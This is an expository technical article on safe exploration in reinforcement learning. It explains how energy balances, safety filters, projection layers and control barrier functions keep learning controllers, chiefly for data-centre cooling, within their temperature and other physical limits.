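# Thermodynamic constraints for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

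## Safe exploration and what thermodynamics tells an agent in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, observes the result and receives a numerical score, the reward. Over many attempts it comes to favour actions that lead to high reward. A bad attempt on a cooling plant, a chemical reactor or an engine can destroy the equipment. Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn without such damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process.

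Thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, helps because engineers know it before the agent takes its first action. If machines put more heat into a room than the cooling removes, the room warms up, and a short calculation gives the temperature rise. An agent that has this calculation does not have to overheat the room to find out.

### A room full of servers

Servers turn electricity into heat, and the cooling systems that remove that heat use more than 40% of a data centre's electricity, according to a survey cited by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, treats the cooling of a single hall as a learning problem. In each 15-minute control period, the agent picks an action, which sets the temperature of the cold air supplied by the air conditioners and its flow rate in kilograms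 per second. It bases the choice on the state, which consists of five measurements (hall temperature, supply air temperature, outdoor temperature, cooling power and server power). The reward goes up when the hall is close to a chosen temperature and down as total power use rises. The agent's rule for turning states into actions is its policy.

The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use 0.99, so a reward 100 periods ahead (a little over a day) counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

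The hall also has a temperature limit, which guidelines from the engineering society ASHRAE put at 32 °C for the common A1 class of servers. Hotter air may shut servers down. States above the limit form the unsafe region, and every control period the plant spends there is a violation.

An agent with no prior knowledge cannot know which settings overheat the hall. Epsilon-greedy, a standard exploration rule, picks a random action some fraction of the time. García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that a randomly exploring agent has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. It may also visit that state many times. Wang and colleagues mention a learning controller for building air conditioning that needed 500,000 interactions, which would take about 14 years at one every 15 minutes.

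More sophisticated exploration does not remove the danger and may increase it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent which follows one coherent exploratory plan for a long time could do more harm than one that acts at random. In a server hall, for example, a bad setting chosen at random lasts one period, while a bad plan keeps heating the room. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies environments in which it is always possible for the agent to be destroyed, and concludes that familiar goals for a learning agent, such as guaranteed optimal behaviour in the long run, are unsuitable there. The agent therefore needs a source of warning other than its own experience.

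### The constrained problem

Written as mathematics, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} r_k\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(s_k \text{ is safe}) > 1-\varepsilon \;\text{ for every } k .$$

Here $s_k$ is the state in control period $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the operator chooses. For the server hall, "safe" means the air is at or below 32 °C. The condition is probabilistic because the servers' workload in the next period, and so their heat, is partly random. Safe exploration requires every policy the agent uses while learning, as well as the final one, to meet this condition.

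The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to every period $k$ separately. A year has 35,040 periods of 15 minutes, so $\varepsilon = 0.001$ still allows about 35 violations a year on average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that the chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. By this bound, an operator who wants at most a 1% chance of any violation in the year needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$, about 3 in 10 million. The bound is cautious because a hot hall tends to stay hot, so violations come in clusters.

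Much of the literature solves an easier problem by limiting only the expected total of violations. A yearly budget of 35 would let a policy overheat the hall for almost nine hours on the hottest day of every year, if it caused no other violations. The step-by-step condition forbids that, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that it is much harder to satisfy, because the policy must keep the system inside the safe region at each step under every random outcome. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a suitably chosen cumulative cost can imply a probabilistic limit, though the two formulations are not equivalent.

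These conditions all count 32.1 °C and 45 °C as one violation each, so a useful experiment reports the size of violations as well as their number.

### The energy balance of a heated volume

To predict a violation, an engineer starts from the first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy. For one well-mixed volume at temperature $T$ it reads

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} \;=\; \dot Q_{\text{gen}} \;+\; \frac{T_o - T}{R} \;+\; \dot m\, c_p\,(T_{\text{in}} - T).$$

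The left side is the rate at which the volume stores heat, where $C$ is its heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree. On the right, $\dot Q_{\text{gen}}$ is the heat generated inside, such as by servers in a data hall or by the reaction in a chemical reactor. The middle term is heat that leaks through the walls from surroundings at temperature $T_o$, and $R$ measures how well the walls resist it. The last term describes the cooling stream. Each second, $\dot m$ kilograms of air enter at $T_{\text{in}}$ and leave at $T$, and $c_p$ is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for a single building zone, with sunlight as an additional heat source. Simulators use more detailed balances. The one in the building simulator EnergyPlus,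 documented in Big Ladder Software's *Basis for the Zone and Air System Integration*, adds up heat from every surface, neighbouring zone and air leak.

The equation shows how little time there can be to respond. A hall of 1,000 cubic metres holds roughly 1.2 tonnes of air. If the airflow stopped while the servers produced 100 kilowatts, and none of that heat went into walls or equipment, the air would warm by one degree every 12 seconds. A hall at 30 °C would cross its limit in under half a minute, long before the agent's next decision.

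When the temperature has settled, the left side is zero. Ignoring the walls, what remains is

$$T = T_{\text{in}} + \frac{\dot Q_{\text{gen}}}{\dot m\, c_p}.$$

Suppose the servers produce 100 kilowatts of heat and air has a $c_p$ of 1.005 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. With supply air at 20 °C and a flow of 10 kilograms per second, the hall settles at about 30 °C. If the agent then proposes cutting the flow to 7 kilograms per second to save fan power, the formula predicts, before any fan slows down, that the hall would settle at 34.2 °C, which is over the limit.

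The first law of thermodynamics requires energy to be conserved, but it would still allow heat to flow unaided from a cool hall into a hot street. The second law rules this out, because unaided heat flows only from hot to cold. This fixes the signs in the equation. $R$ must be positive, so the walls bring heat in whenever it is warmer outside, and a negative fitted value means that something is wrong with the fit. The second law also means that supply air cannot cool a hall of running servers below the air's own temperature. On a 35 °C day, no amount of untreated outside air will bring the hall under 32 °C. That takes a compressor, which uses electricity to raise refrigerant vapour to a high pressure so that it can give off its heat outdoors. The agent's reward encourages it to save electricity, including the compressor's, and so encourages it to let the hall warm towards the limit.

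### Law, model and limit

"Thermodynamic constraint" is a slightly misleading phrase, since it runs together a law, a model and a limit.

No agent can break the law of conservation of energy, so there is nothing to enforce. The law holds exactly whether a hall is at 22 °C or 40 °C.

The formula that predicts the next temperature is a transition model. Engineers base it on conservation of energy, but they also simplify it and fit some of its numbers to data. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes such equations as approximations that rest on assumptions particular to each field. In the server hall, Wang and colleagues assume that the air mixes evenly, and they fit one parameter, which represents the air's capacity to carry heat, to records from the plant. The longer version of their work, *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement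 Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), explains that the mixing assumption can fail where different equipment and workloads heat different parts of a hall. The model's single temperature is then wrong for the hotter parts, even though energy is still conserved there.

The 32 °C is an operating limit. People set it, people can change it, and an agent can certainly break it.

So the law helps engineers forecast which actions will cross a limit that people chose. Because the same balance holds on both sides of the limit, they can fit the model to records of safe operation and still have a reason to trust it at 34 °C. A general-purpose neural network fitted to those records offers no such built-in reason. Some physical knowledge is useful even without a full model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes an emerging line of work that checks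 learned policies for physically sensible monotonic behaviour. For example, more air at the same supply temperature should never make the hall hotter.

### Ways of restricting the agent

Reward shaping is the simplest way to discourage violations and needs no model. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the plant is in or too near the unsafe region. In Wang and colleagues' version, the penalty grows with each degree outside a preferred band. The penalty sets how the reward weighs degrees against kilowatts, but it doesn't block violations. The agent learns this weighting by incurring the penalty, so some violations have to happen first. Later measurements in data halls show how many violations occur.

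The alternatives put a safety filter, also called a shield or safety layer, between agent and plant. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe its core as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the filter can verify action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. A sound filter may turn down some actions that were in fact safe. It must never pass an unsafe one. What differs is how the filter treats an action that scores 0:

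- Action masking removes it from the choices before the agent picks. If the agent chooses by probabilities, the filter sets those of unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one.
- Action replacement lets the agent pick freely, then swaps an unsafe pick for any safe action. The substitute can be random, or it can come from a fallback controller, a conventional controller that engineers already trust.
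- Projection swaps the unsafe pick for the nearest safe action, by solving $\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a\rVert$ subject to $\varphi(s,a') = 1$.

The table applies each of them to the agent's proposal of 20 °C and 7 kilograms per second. For masking, the supply temperature is fixed at 20 °C and the agent can choose a flow rate of 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 kilograms per second. For projection, one degree and one kilogram per second count as equal distances.

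| Method | What reaches the plant | Predicted hall temperature | Acts before or after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 20 °C, 7 kg/s, with a penalty later | 34.2 °C | After |
| Action masking | 20 °C, and 9 or 10 kg/s | 31.1 or 30.0 °C | Before |
| Replacement, random safe action | For example 16 °C, 9 kg/s | 27.1 °C | Before |
| Replacement, fallback at full cooling | 10 °C, 15 kg/s | 16.6 °C | Before, if a prediction triggers it |
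| Projection | 19.4 °C, 7.9 kg/s | 32.0 °C | Before |

The row on fallback control includes a qualification because the timing of a takeover depends on what triggers it. In the simple form that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, the conventional controller takes over only after a sensor has detected an unsafe state, so each takeover follows at least one violation. If a forecast triggers the takeover instead, the same controller acts before the violation occurs.

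Projection changes the agent's proposed action the least, which makes it attractive for saving energy. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) recommends a form of it for data centres, with a thermodynamic model as the safety layer and a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the corrected action. But projection also puts the plant exactly on the limit, which leaves no room for model error. If the real temperature rise is 5% larger than the model predicts, the projected action in the table leads to 32.6 °C, which violates the limit. The same error would barely change the temperature under the fallback action. An engineer can add a margin by giving the filter a stricter limit, such as 31 °C, but this requires extra cooling.

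This is why a filter's guarantee can only be as good as its model. Krasowski and colleagues sort methods by how strong a safety guarantee they give. Reward shaping offers a soft constraint and no formal guarantee. Filters with probabilistic models occasionally miss an unsafe action. A hard guarantee requires a model whose range of predictions covers everything the real plant might do, including measurement error and outside disturbances.

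Checking one step ahead may not be enough either. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and to limit wear the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it above 93 litres, even though 94 litres is itself a safe level. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and fills the tank to at least 4 litres. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield can be built without that knowledge, using the range of the flows and the fact that water is conserved. For systems with more complicated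 dynamics, the states from which a safe way forward always exists form a control invariant set, which matters most in a reactor that heats itself.

### Where the ideas came from

Researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s. In 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki defined the risk of a state as the probability that the policy ends up in an "error state" from there. García and Fernández adopted that framework for an algorithm that starts from a trusted baseline controller, adds small random changes to its actions, and returns control to the baseline whenever the state is too far from anything in its memory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later listed safe exploration among the problems of AI safety, while acknowledging that it was arguably the most studied problem on the list. Its examples include industrial control systems and crashing robot helicopters. It also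 describes the idea behind every thermodynamic filter, which is to use a model to predict whether an action would leave the safe region. The paper questions whether designers can foresee and hard-code every failure of a complex system such as a power grid. An energy balance does not solve that problem in general, because it covers only failures that show up as heat.

Shielding came from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct. Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety rules while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning, with a shield that either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects unsafe actions after the agent chooses them. They proved that their shields block an action only if it could lead to a violation under the given description of the environment,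 which someone had to write beforehand. Newer shields learn this description. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield during training, and in most of its test environments the agent committed about as many violations as with an ideal "oracle" shield. In some environments, the agent's reward dropped after an update and recovered as the policy adapted to the new shield.

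## A safety layer learned from logged data

An energy balance can predict what an action will do to a plant, but so can a model learned from the plant's records, without a physical formula. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety filter based on this idea, designed for data centre cooling units and robots. This "safety layer" uses almost no physics beyond the assumption that temperatures, pressures and positions change smoothly, so it provides a baseline for judging how much a known physical law helps.

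The goal was to have no violations at any point during learning. Companies often have logs of past operation, but people or complicated software chose the logged actions by rules that are hard to write down. Many earlier methods for learning safely from logs require those rules. The safety layer requires only the plant's state, the action taken and the state that followed.

### A straight-line model and its projection

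Let $c$ be the present reading of a limited quantity, such as air temperature, and $C$ its limit. (Here $C$ is not a heat capacity.) The action $a$ is a list of numbers, one for each setting. Dalal and colleagues predict the next reading $c'$ with

$$c' \approx c + g(s)\cdot a .$$

A small neural network takes the state $s$ and outputs $g$, a list of slopes that each give the change in the reading per unit of one setting. The slopes can depend on the state in a complicated way, but within any one state the effect of the action is linear. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of $(c' - c - g(s)\cdot a)^2$ over the recorded steps, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each limit has its own network, and 10 hidden neurons were enough in every test.

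The filter then projects the agent's proposal $a$ to the nearest action $a^*$ that satisfies $c + g\cdot a^* \le C$. For an unsafe proposal, $a^*$ lies exactly on the boundary, where $c + g\cdot a^* = C$. The shortest path to the boundary runs along $g$, because a move at right angles to $g$ leaves the predicted reading unchanged. So $a^* = a - \lambda g$ for some number $\lambda$. Substituting this into the boundary equation gives $c + g\cdot a - \lambda\, g\cdot g = C$, and solving for $\lambda$ yields

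$$a^* = a - \left[\frac{g\cdot a + c - C}{g\cdot g}\right]_+ g ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the predicted overshoot, and the division by $g\cdot g$ converts it into a distance in the space of actions. The whole calculation takes three lines of code.

In the server hall, let $a$ be the change from the present settings of 20 °C and 10 kilograms per second, which hold the air at about 30 °C. Assume that the hall settles within one control period. Near these settings, one more degree of supply air warms the hall by 1 degree, and one more kilogram per second cools it by about 1 degree, so $g = (1, -1)$. The agent proposes to cut the flow by 3 kilograms per second, so $a = (0, -3)$. The model predicts 33 °C, which is 1 degree over the limit. Since $g \cdot g = 2$, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and

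$$a^* = (0,-3) - 0.5\,(1,-1) = (-0.5,\,-2.5).$$

The plant receives supply air at 19.5 °C and 7.5 kilograms per second, for which the model predicts exactly 32 °C.

### Balls, spaceships and zero violations

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, none involving heat, though other researchers later tried a linear layer on a data hall. In the one- and three-dimensional Ball tasks, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumps every two seconds, and the episode ends if the ball leaves a box with sides of length 1. In the two Spaceship tasks, the agent fires thrusters to reach a target without touching the walls. The ball obeys a first-order differential equation, as a warming room does, while the spaceship has inertia and obeys a second-order equation, which the researchers compare to pumping masses of water. To leave room for inertia, they set the layer's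 limits 0.1 inside each face of the box and 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of width 1.

Dalal and colleagues compared three versions of one learning algorithm, DDPG: one with the safety layer, one with reward shaping and one with neither. For reward shaping, they tried penalty zones of six widths along the boundaries. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task without a clear pattern. DDPG with the safety layer had no violations in 10 runs of each task.

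The layer also sped up learning. In the Spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because without it episodes kept ending at a wall before the agent found any reward.

The count of zero excludes data collection. Before training, the agent took random actions for 1,000 episodes per task, and an episode stopped early if it crossed a limit. Crossing a limit is harmless in a simulator, but on a real plant old logs would have to replace those episodes, and they may be a poor substitute. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed through each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Logs from a plant whose operators leave the settings alone for hours would resemble these fixed-action episodes.

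### Several limits and curved responses

The closed form assumes that at most one limit binds at a time. Given several limits, it calculates a $\lambda$ for each and corrects only for the limit with the largest $\lambda$. This works for a ball near one wall, but in a plant, correcting for one limit can violate another. Suppose the supply air in the server hall must stay at or above 19.8 °C to prevent condensation. The agent proposes 20 °C, which satisfies this limit, so the $\lambda$ for condensation is 0. The formula therefore corrects only for the hall temperature and lowers the supply air to 19.5 °C, which violates the condensation limit. Under the same straight-line model, the closest action that satisfies both limits is 19.8 °C and 7.8 kilograms per second.

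One remedy, which Dalal and colleagues mention but do not use, is to try every combination of limits that might bind. *CALOS* (2026) does this for a quadrotor with five limits on a three-component torque. At most three independent limits can bind at once, which leaves 26 combinations. The filter calculates a correction for each and keeps the smallest one that satisfies all five limits. When no action satisfies every limit, *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) first relaxes the limits by the smallest total amount that makes a solution possible. This still requires someone to decide which limits matter most, and the paper treats them all equally.

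Curvature is a more basic problem for cooling. The temperature rise across the hall is inversely proportional to the flow, so each further cut of the same size warms the air more than the one before. In the worked example, the model predicts exactly 32 °C for the corrected action, but the energy balance gives 32.8 °C, which violates the limit. A steeper slope of −1.42 gives the right answer for a cut of 3 kilograms per second, but for an increase of 3 it predicts 4.3 degrees of cooling where the energy balance gives 2.3.

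*ENFORCE* (2025) explains that projecting once onto a linear approximation of a curved constraint cannot guarantee that the constraint itself is met, and repeats the projection until the remaining error is small enough. In the server hall, recalculating the slopes from the energy balance at 19.5 °C and 7.5 kilograms per second and projecting again gives 19.3 °C and 7.8 kilograms per second, for which the energy balance predicts 32.02 °C. The network of Dalal and colleagues, however, gives the same slopes for every action in a given state, so a second projection would change nothing.

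Another option is to add a margin, as *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) does with an upper bound on the error of the straight-line approximation. The filter then rejects somewhat more actions than necessary. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) handles ellipsoidal limits and proves that, with suitable step sizes, the output respects the limit after any number of correction steps. The proof covers only the shape of the limit, so model error remains.

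### A barrier around a partly known model

The safety layer also checks only the next step. Dalal and colleagues accept this because they consider plants in which one action, or a few, can still avert a violation. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, instead restrict how fast the plant may approach a limit. They also start with some knowledge of the plant. Their method, RL-CBF, writes the next state as

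$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + G(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t).$$

The known part consists of $f$, which is what the plant does by itself, and $G$, which is the effect of the action. This part may be crude. The method uses data to learn the remainder $d$, which is what the known part gets wrong.

It does so with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives both a best estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state. From past measurements $y$ of the remainder, it calculates

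$$\mu(s) = k^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - k^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k .$$

The kernel function $k(s,s')$ scores how similar two states are. The vector $k$ holds the scores between the new state and the measured ones, the matrix $K$ holds the scores among the measured ones, $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The estimate relies mainly on measurements from similar states, and the standard deviation is large when no similar states have been measured. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng and colleagues keep only the latest 1,000 or so.

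The limit enters through a function $h(s)$ that is positive in the interior of the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the server hall, $h = 32 - T$ would do. It is a control barrier function if, from every safe state, some allowed action achieves

$$h(s_{t+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1 .$$

The safe set is then a control invariant set. The number $\eta$ is the largest fraction of the remaining distance to the limit that the plant may cover in one step. If the limit is 32 °C and $\eta = 0.5$, a hall at 30 °C may warm to 31 °C in the next step, then to 31.5 °C, and so on without ever reaching 32 °C. With $\eta = 1$, it may warm all the way to 32 °C in one step.

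The filter makes the smallest change to the agent's action that meets this condition even if $d$ is $k_\delta$ standard deviations worse than its estimate. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.2 degrees and $k_\delta = 2$, the predicted temperature for the hall at 30 °C can be at most 30.6 °C, which leaves 0.4 degrees for model error. As measurements accumulate, $\sigma$ shrinks and the filter restricts the agent less. If no available action meets the condition, the filter picks the one that comes closest.

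Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF on two simulated problems. In the first, the agent must balance a pendulum upright while keeping it within 1 radian of vertical. The known model had both the mass and the length wrong by 40%. Two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, violated the limit severely when they ran alone. With the filter, neither left the safe region, and both learned faster. Early in training, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region. By the end, the filter had nothing left to correct, because the method adds earlier corrections to the agent's new proposals.

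In the second problem, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and tried to save fuel. Its model of its own car left out a drag term, and its model of the other drivers was inaccurate. The barrier enforced a gap of 2 metres. Almost every trial without the filter had collisions, even late in training. There were no violations with the filter, even though DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, so the protection did not depend on successful learning.

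### What "with high probability" assumes

RL-CBF comes with a proof that the plant stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$. Several conditions come with it.

The true remainder must lie within $k_\delta$ standard deviations of the estimate. For $k_\delta = 2$, this holds 95% of the time at a single state. A guarantee for a whole run needs a larger $k_\delta$, just as a violation limit set for each control period must be stricter to cover a whole run. The standard deviation is reliable only if the kernel suits the plant and the noise is Gaussian and independent.

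The equation also lets $d$ depend on the state but not on the action. The pendulum test does not quite meet this condition, because with mass and length both 40% too high, the known model understates the effect of a given torque by a factor of 2.7, and the error grows with the torque the agent chooses. The filter still kept the pendulum safe, but the proof does not strictly cover this case. A cooling plant with a badly calibrated flow meter would have the same problem, because the error would grow with the airflow.

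Finally, someone has to supply a valid $h$, which Cheng and colleagues call a significant assumption. The function $32 - T$ is a barrier only if the cooling can always hold the hall at its limit, and it may be unable to do so on a very hot day with all servers busy.

### Barriers after 2019

Much of the later work tries to remove that last assumption. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, note that a valid barrier for a general nonlinear system requires a complex function. Zhao et al., in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, construct one by querying a simulator, without needing to know its equations. Their method had no violations on the Safety Gym benchmark and earned 95% ± 9% of the reward of leading safe-learning methods. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, train an additional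 backup policy to enlarge the region known to be safe, and report no violations during training on a pendulum.

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, object to learning a model and a barrier separately because their errors compound. They instead learn a single function of state and action that is zero or negative when the action is safe, so the filter needs no transition model while it runs. They can prove that the limits hold if a trusted expert controller guides the learning and the learning error is bounded. If they use reinforcement learning alone, the error may be unbounded and there is no formal guarantee.

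Experiments on real equipment are rarer in this literature. *Neural Barriers* (2026) learns the remainder $d$ online in physical experiments with wind turbulence, and bases its safety margin on a quantile of the prediction errors. Its controller stayed safe throughout, but was steadier at the start with more prior training.

*Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2026) describes an agent that tunes the heat pump cooling the cabin of an electric car. The agent's action is to set a target for subcooling, which is how many degrees below its boiling point the liquid refrigerant is when it leaves the condenser. More subcooling raises the pressure, which must stay under a limit. The agent tries a target, waits for the system to settle and measures the efficiency. A Gaussian process then estimates the efficiency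 of untried targets. The barrier is a number that grows as the pressure nears its limit, and the agent's steps towards the limit shrink in proportion. The method needs no model of the heat pump, but it requires a safe starting point and the knowledge that pressure changes in one direction as subcooling increases.

On the test bench, the agent kept the pressure under its limit at all three operating points and came within 2% of the best efficiency after seven or eight trials. The barrier was hardly needed, however, because the best targets were between 14.4 and 16 degrees, the agent started at 15, and the pressure would have reached its limit only at 21 degrees or more. The conventional controller was also within 2% of the best efficiency, so the agent's advantage was the 69% cut in calibration time.

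An earlier simulation in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) was a harder test of the barrier, because the best target was 24 degrees and the pressure reached its limit at 25. The agent stopped at 23.7 degrees, at the edge of its safety margin, after 18 trials and 1.5 hours. Random exploration took 2.1 hours and always trying the most uncertain target took 1.8 hours, and both exceeded the pressure limit.

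### A constraint that operators can read

A neural network's slopes and a Gaussian process's estimates are hard for an engineer to check. *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator* (Colen, Schram and colleagues, 2025) learns a formula instead. The method is applied to a simulation of CEBAF, an electron accelerator in Virginia. Its north section has 197 cavities that push the electrons forward, and the agent sets the field strength $G_i$ of each. The beam must gain 1,050 ± 2 MeV of energy while the agent tries to reduce the heat in the cavities, the rate of emergency shutdowns, or both.

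The method starts from a list of candidate terms, such as each $G_i$ and products of them, and fits a coefficient to each term during training. In a small version with eight cavities, nearly all the coefficients came out close to zero, which left

$$E = 20.08 + 0.69\,G_0 + 1.48\,G_1 + \dots + 1.29\,G_7 .$$

The simulator's true law is also a sum with one term per cavity, $E = \sum_i G_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the length of cavity $i$. After allowing for the scaling of the settings, Colen and colleagues found that the learned coefficients matched the true ones.

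During training, the policy incurs a penalty when the formula predicts an energy outside the permitted band. The formula does not filter actions, so the method is closer to reward shaping than to projection. Unlike in reward shaping, the training procedure can use the formula to determine how each cavity affects the energy. The table shows how many of eight runs on the full section ended within the band. TD3, the standard algorithm, had only a penalty in its reward.

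| Agent | Reducing heat | Reducing shutdowns | Reducing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TD3 with a learned network | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| TD3 with a learned formula | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The network did slightly better here, but it was accurate only near the settings that the agent had chosen. When Colen and colleagues asked for good settings across 500 weightings of heat against shutdowns, the agent with the network failed to stay within the energy band. The agent with the formula stayed within it and covered the range of trade-offs better than plain TD3 (a score of 60.4 against 36.3).

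On the full section, though, the formula took about 50,000 training steps to stabilise, and the agent's settings did not start to improve until then. In the eight-cavity version, rewards fell at first because the policy was following a wrong formula. An agent in earlier work, which had an accurate simulator from the start, learned faster and found settings with less heat. A server hall's energy balance is also short enough to learn this way, since it contains only single quantities and products of airflow and temperature. But engineers already know which terms belong in it and only need to fit the coefficients.

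## Keeping a data hall below its temperature limit with an energy balance

The linear safety layer kept a ball and a spaceship safe in every run, but a data hall's temperature responds nonlinearly to airflow. Wang and colleagues tested such a layer on a simulated hall alongside their own method, Safari, whose filter forecasts temperature with an energy balance. Both filters use projection, so comparing them gives a fair idea of how much a known physical law helps.

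The hall is a single, well-mixed room simulated in EnergyPlus. By default, it has Singapore's weather and a chilled-water cooling system. The servers run at 50% of capacity from midnight to 6:00, 75% until 8:00, 100% until 18:00 and 80% for the rest of the day. An agent learns for 50 days, or 4,800 control periods of 15 minutes. Learning then stops, and the final policy controls the hall for a year. The benchmark is EnergyPlus's built-in controller, which only tries to hold the hall at a target temperature.

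### Reward shaping on its own

The first agent had no filter. With a target of 21 °C, its reward in each control period was

$$r = e^{-0.5\,(T-21)^2} \;-\; \frac{P_{\text{total}}}{100{,}000} \;-\; 0.1\,d ,$$

where $T$ is the hall temperature, $P_{\text{total}}$ is the power of servers and cooling in watts, and $d$ is the number of degrees by which the hall lies outside a band from 19.5 to 22.5 °C. The first term is a bonus that equals 1 at the target and nearly vanishes three degrees away.

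With these weights, an agent at 33 °C loses the whole bonus and receives a penalty of 1.05, which together lower its reward as much as 205 kilowatts of extra power would. The entire site used less than that on average, so no saving on cooling could make up for the loss.

The learning algorithm, DDPG, trains two neural networks, the policy $\mu$ and a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the discounted sum of rewards that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\,Q(s', \mu(s'))$, where $s'$ is the next state, and then shifts the policy towards actions with a higher $Q$. But for an action that overheats the hall, $Q$ is a guess until the agent has tried a similar action.

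There were more than 1,000 violations in 50 days, over a fifth of all control periods. They were most frequent in the first 10 days. Some exceeded the limit by more than 15 degrees, even though the target was 11 degrees below it. Air at 47 °C is too hot for any of the four main classes of server hardware. TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* gives ASHRAE's allowable maximum as 32 to 45 °C, depending on the class, and the recommended maximum as 27 °C for all four. Changing the target temperature did not solve the problem.

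The trained agent, by contrast, held the hall close to its target and used 20 to 25% less power than the conventional controller. It did this by supplying less air at a lower temperature. Colder air lets the fans inside the servers turn more slowly, and the servers' own power use fell by more than 20%.

The reported saving looks high. Electronics Cooling's *A Simple Method to Understand Trade Offs in Data Center Cooling* (2015) reproduces ASHRAE curves on which server power rises by up to 20% as the incoming air warms from 15 to 35 °C. On those curves, cooling the air from 35 to 15 °C would save at most 17%, and the conventional controller's hall was already well below 35 °C. Much of the saving therefore probably depends on how the simulator models server fans. Some saving from cooler air is still plausible, though. The article finds that total cooling power for heavily used servers is lowest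 with incoming air at about 23 °C, because fans use much more power when the air is hotter.

### Starting from a copy of the old controller

Safari has two stages, and the first takes place before the agent controls anything. A data centre's management system usually holds records of the states $s_m$ that the conventional controller encountered and the actions $a_m$ it took. Training adjusts the agent's policy to minimise

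$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \mu(s_m) - a_m \rVert^2 ,$$

the average squared difference between the agent's action and the old controller's over $M$ recorded periods. The agent starts work as an imitation of a controller that engineers trust.

Imitation alone kept the hall safe for three days. Violations began on the fourth day, when the agents started to look for better policies, and continued until about the twentieth. There were still fewer violations in total than without imitation. In the longer version of their work, Wang and colleagues report that agents with imitation settled at a good level of reward after around 50 days, while agents without it needed around 400.

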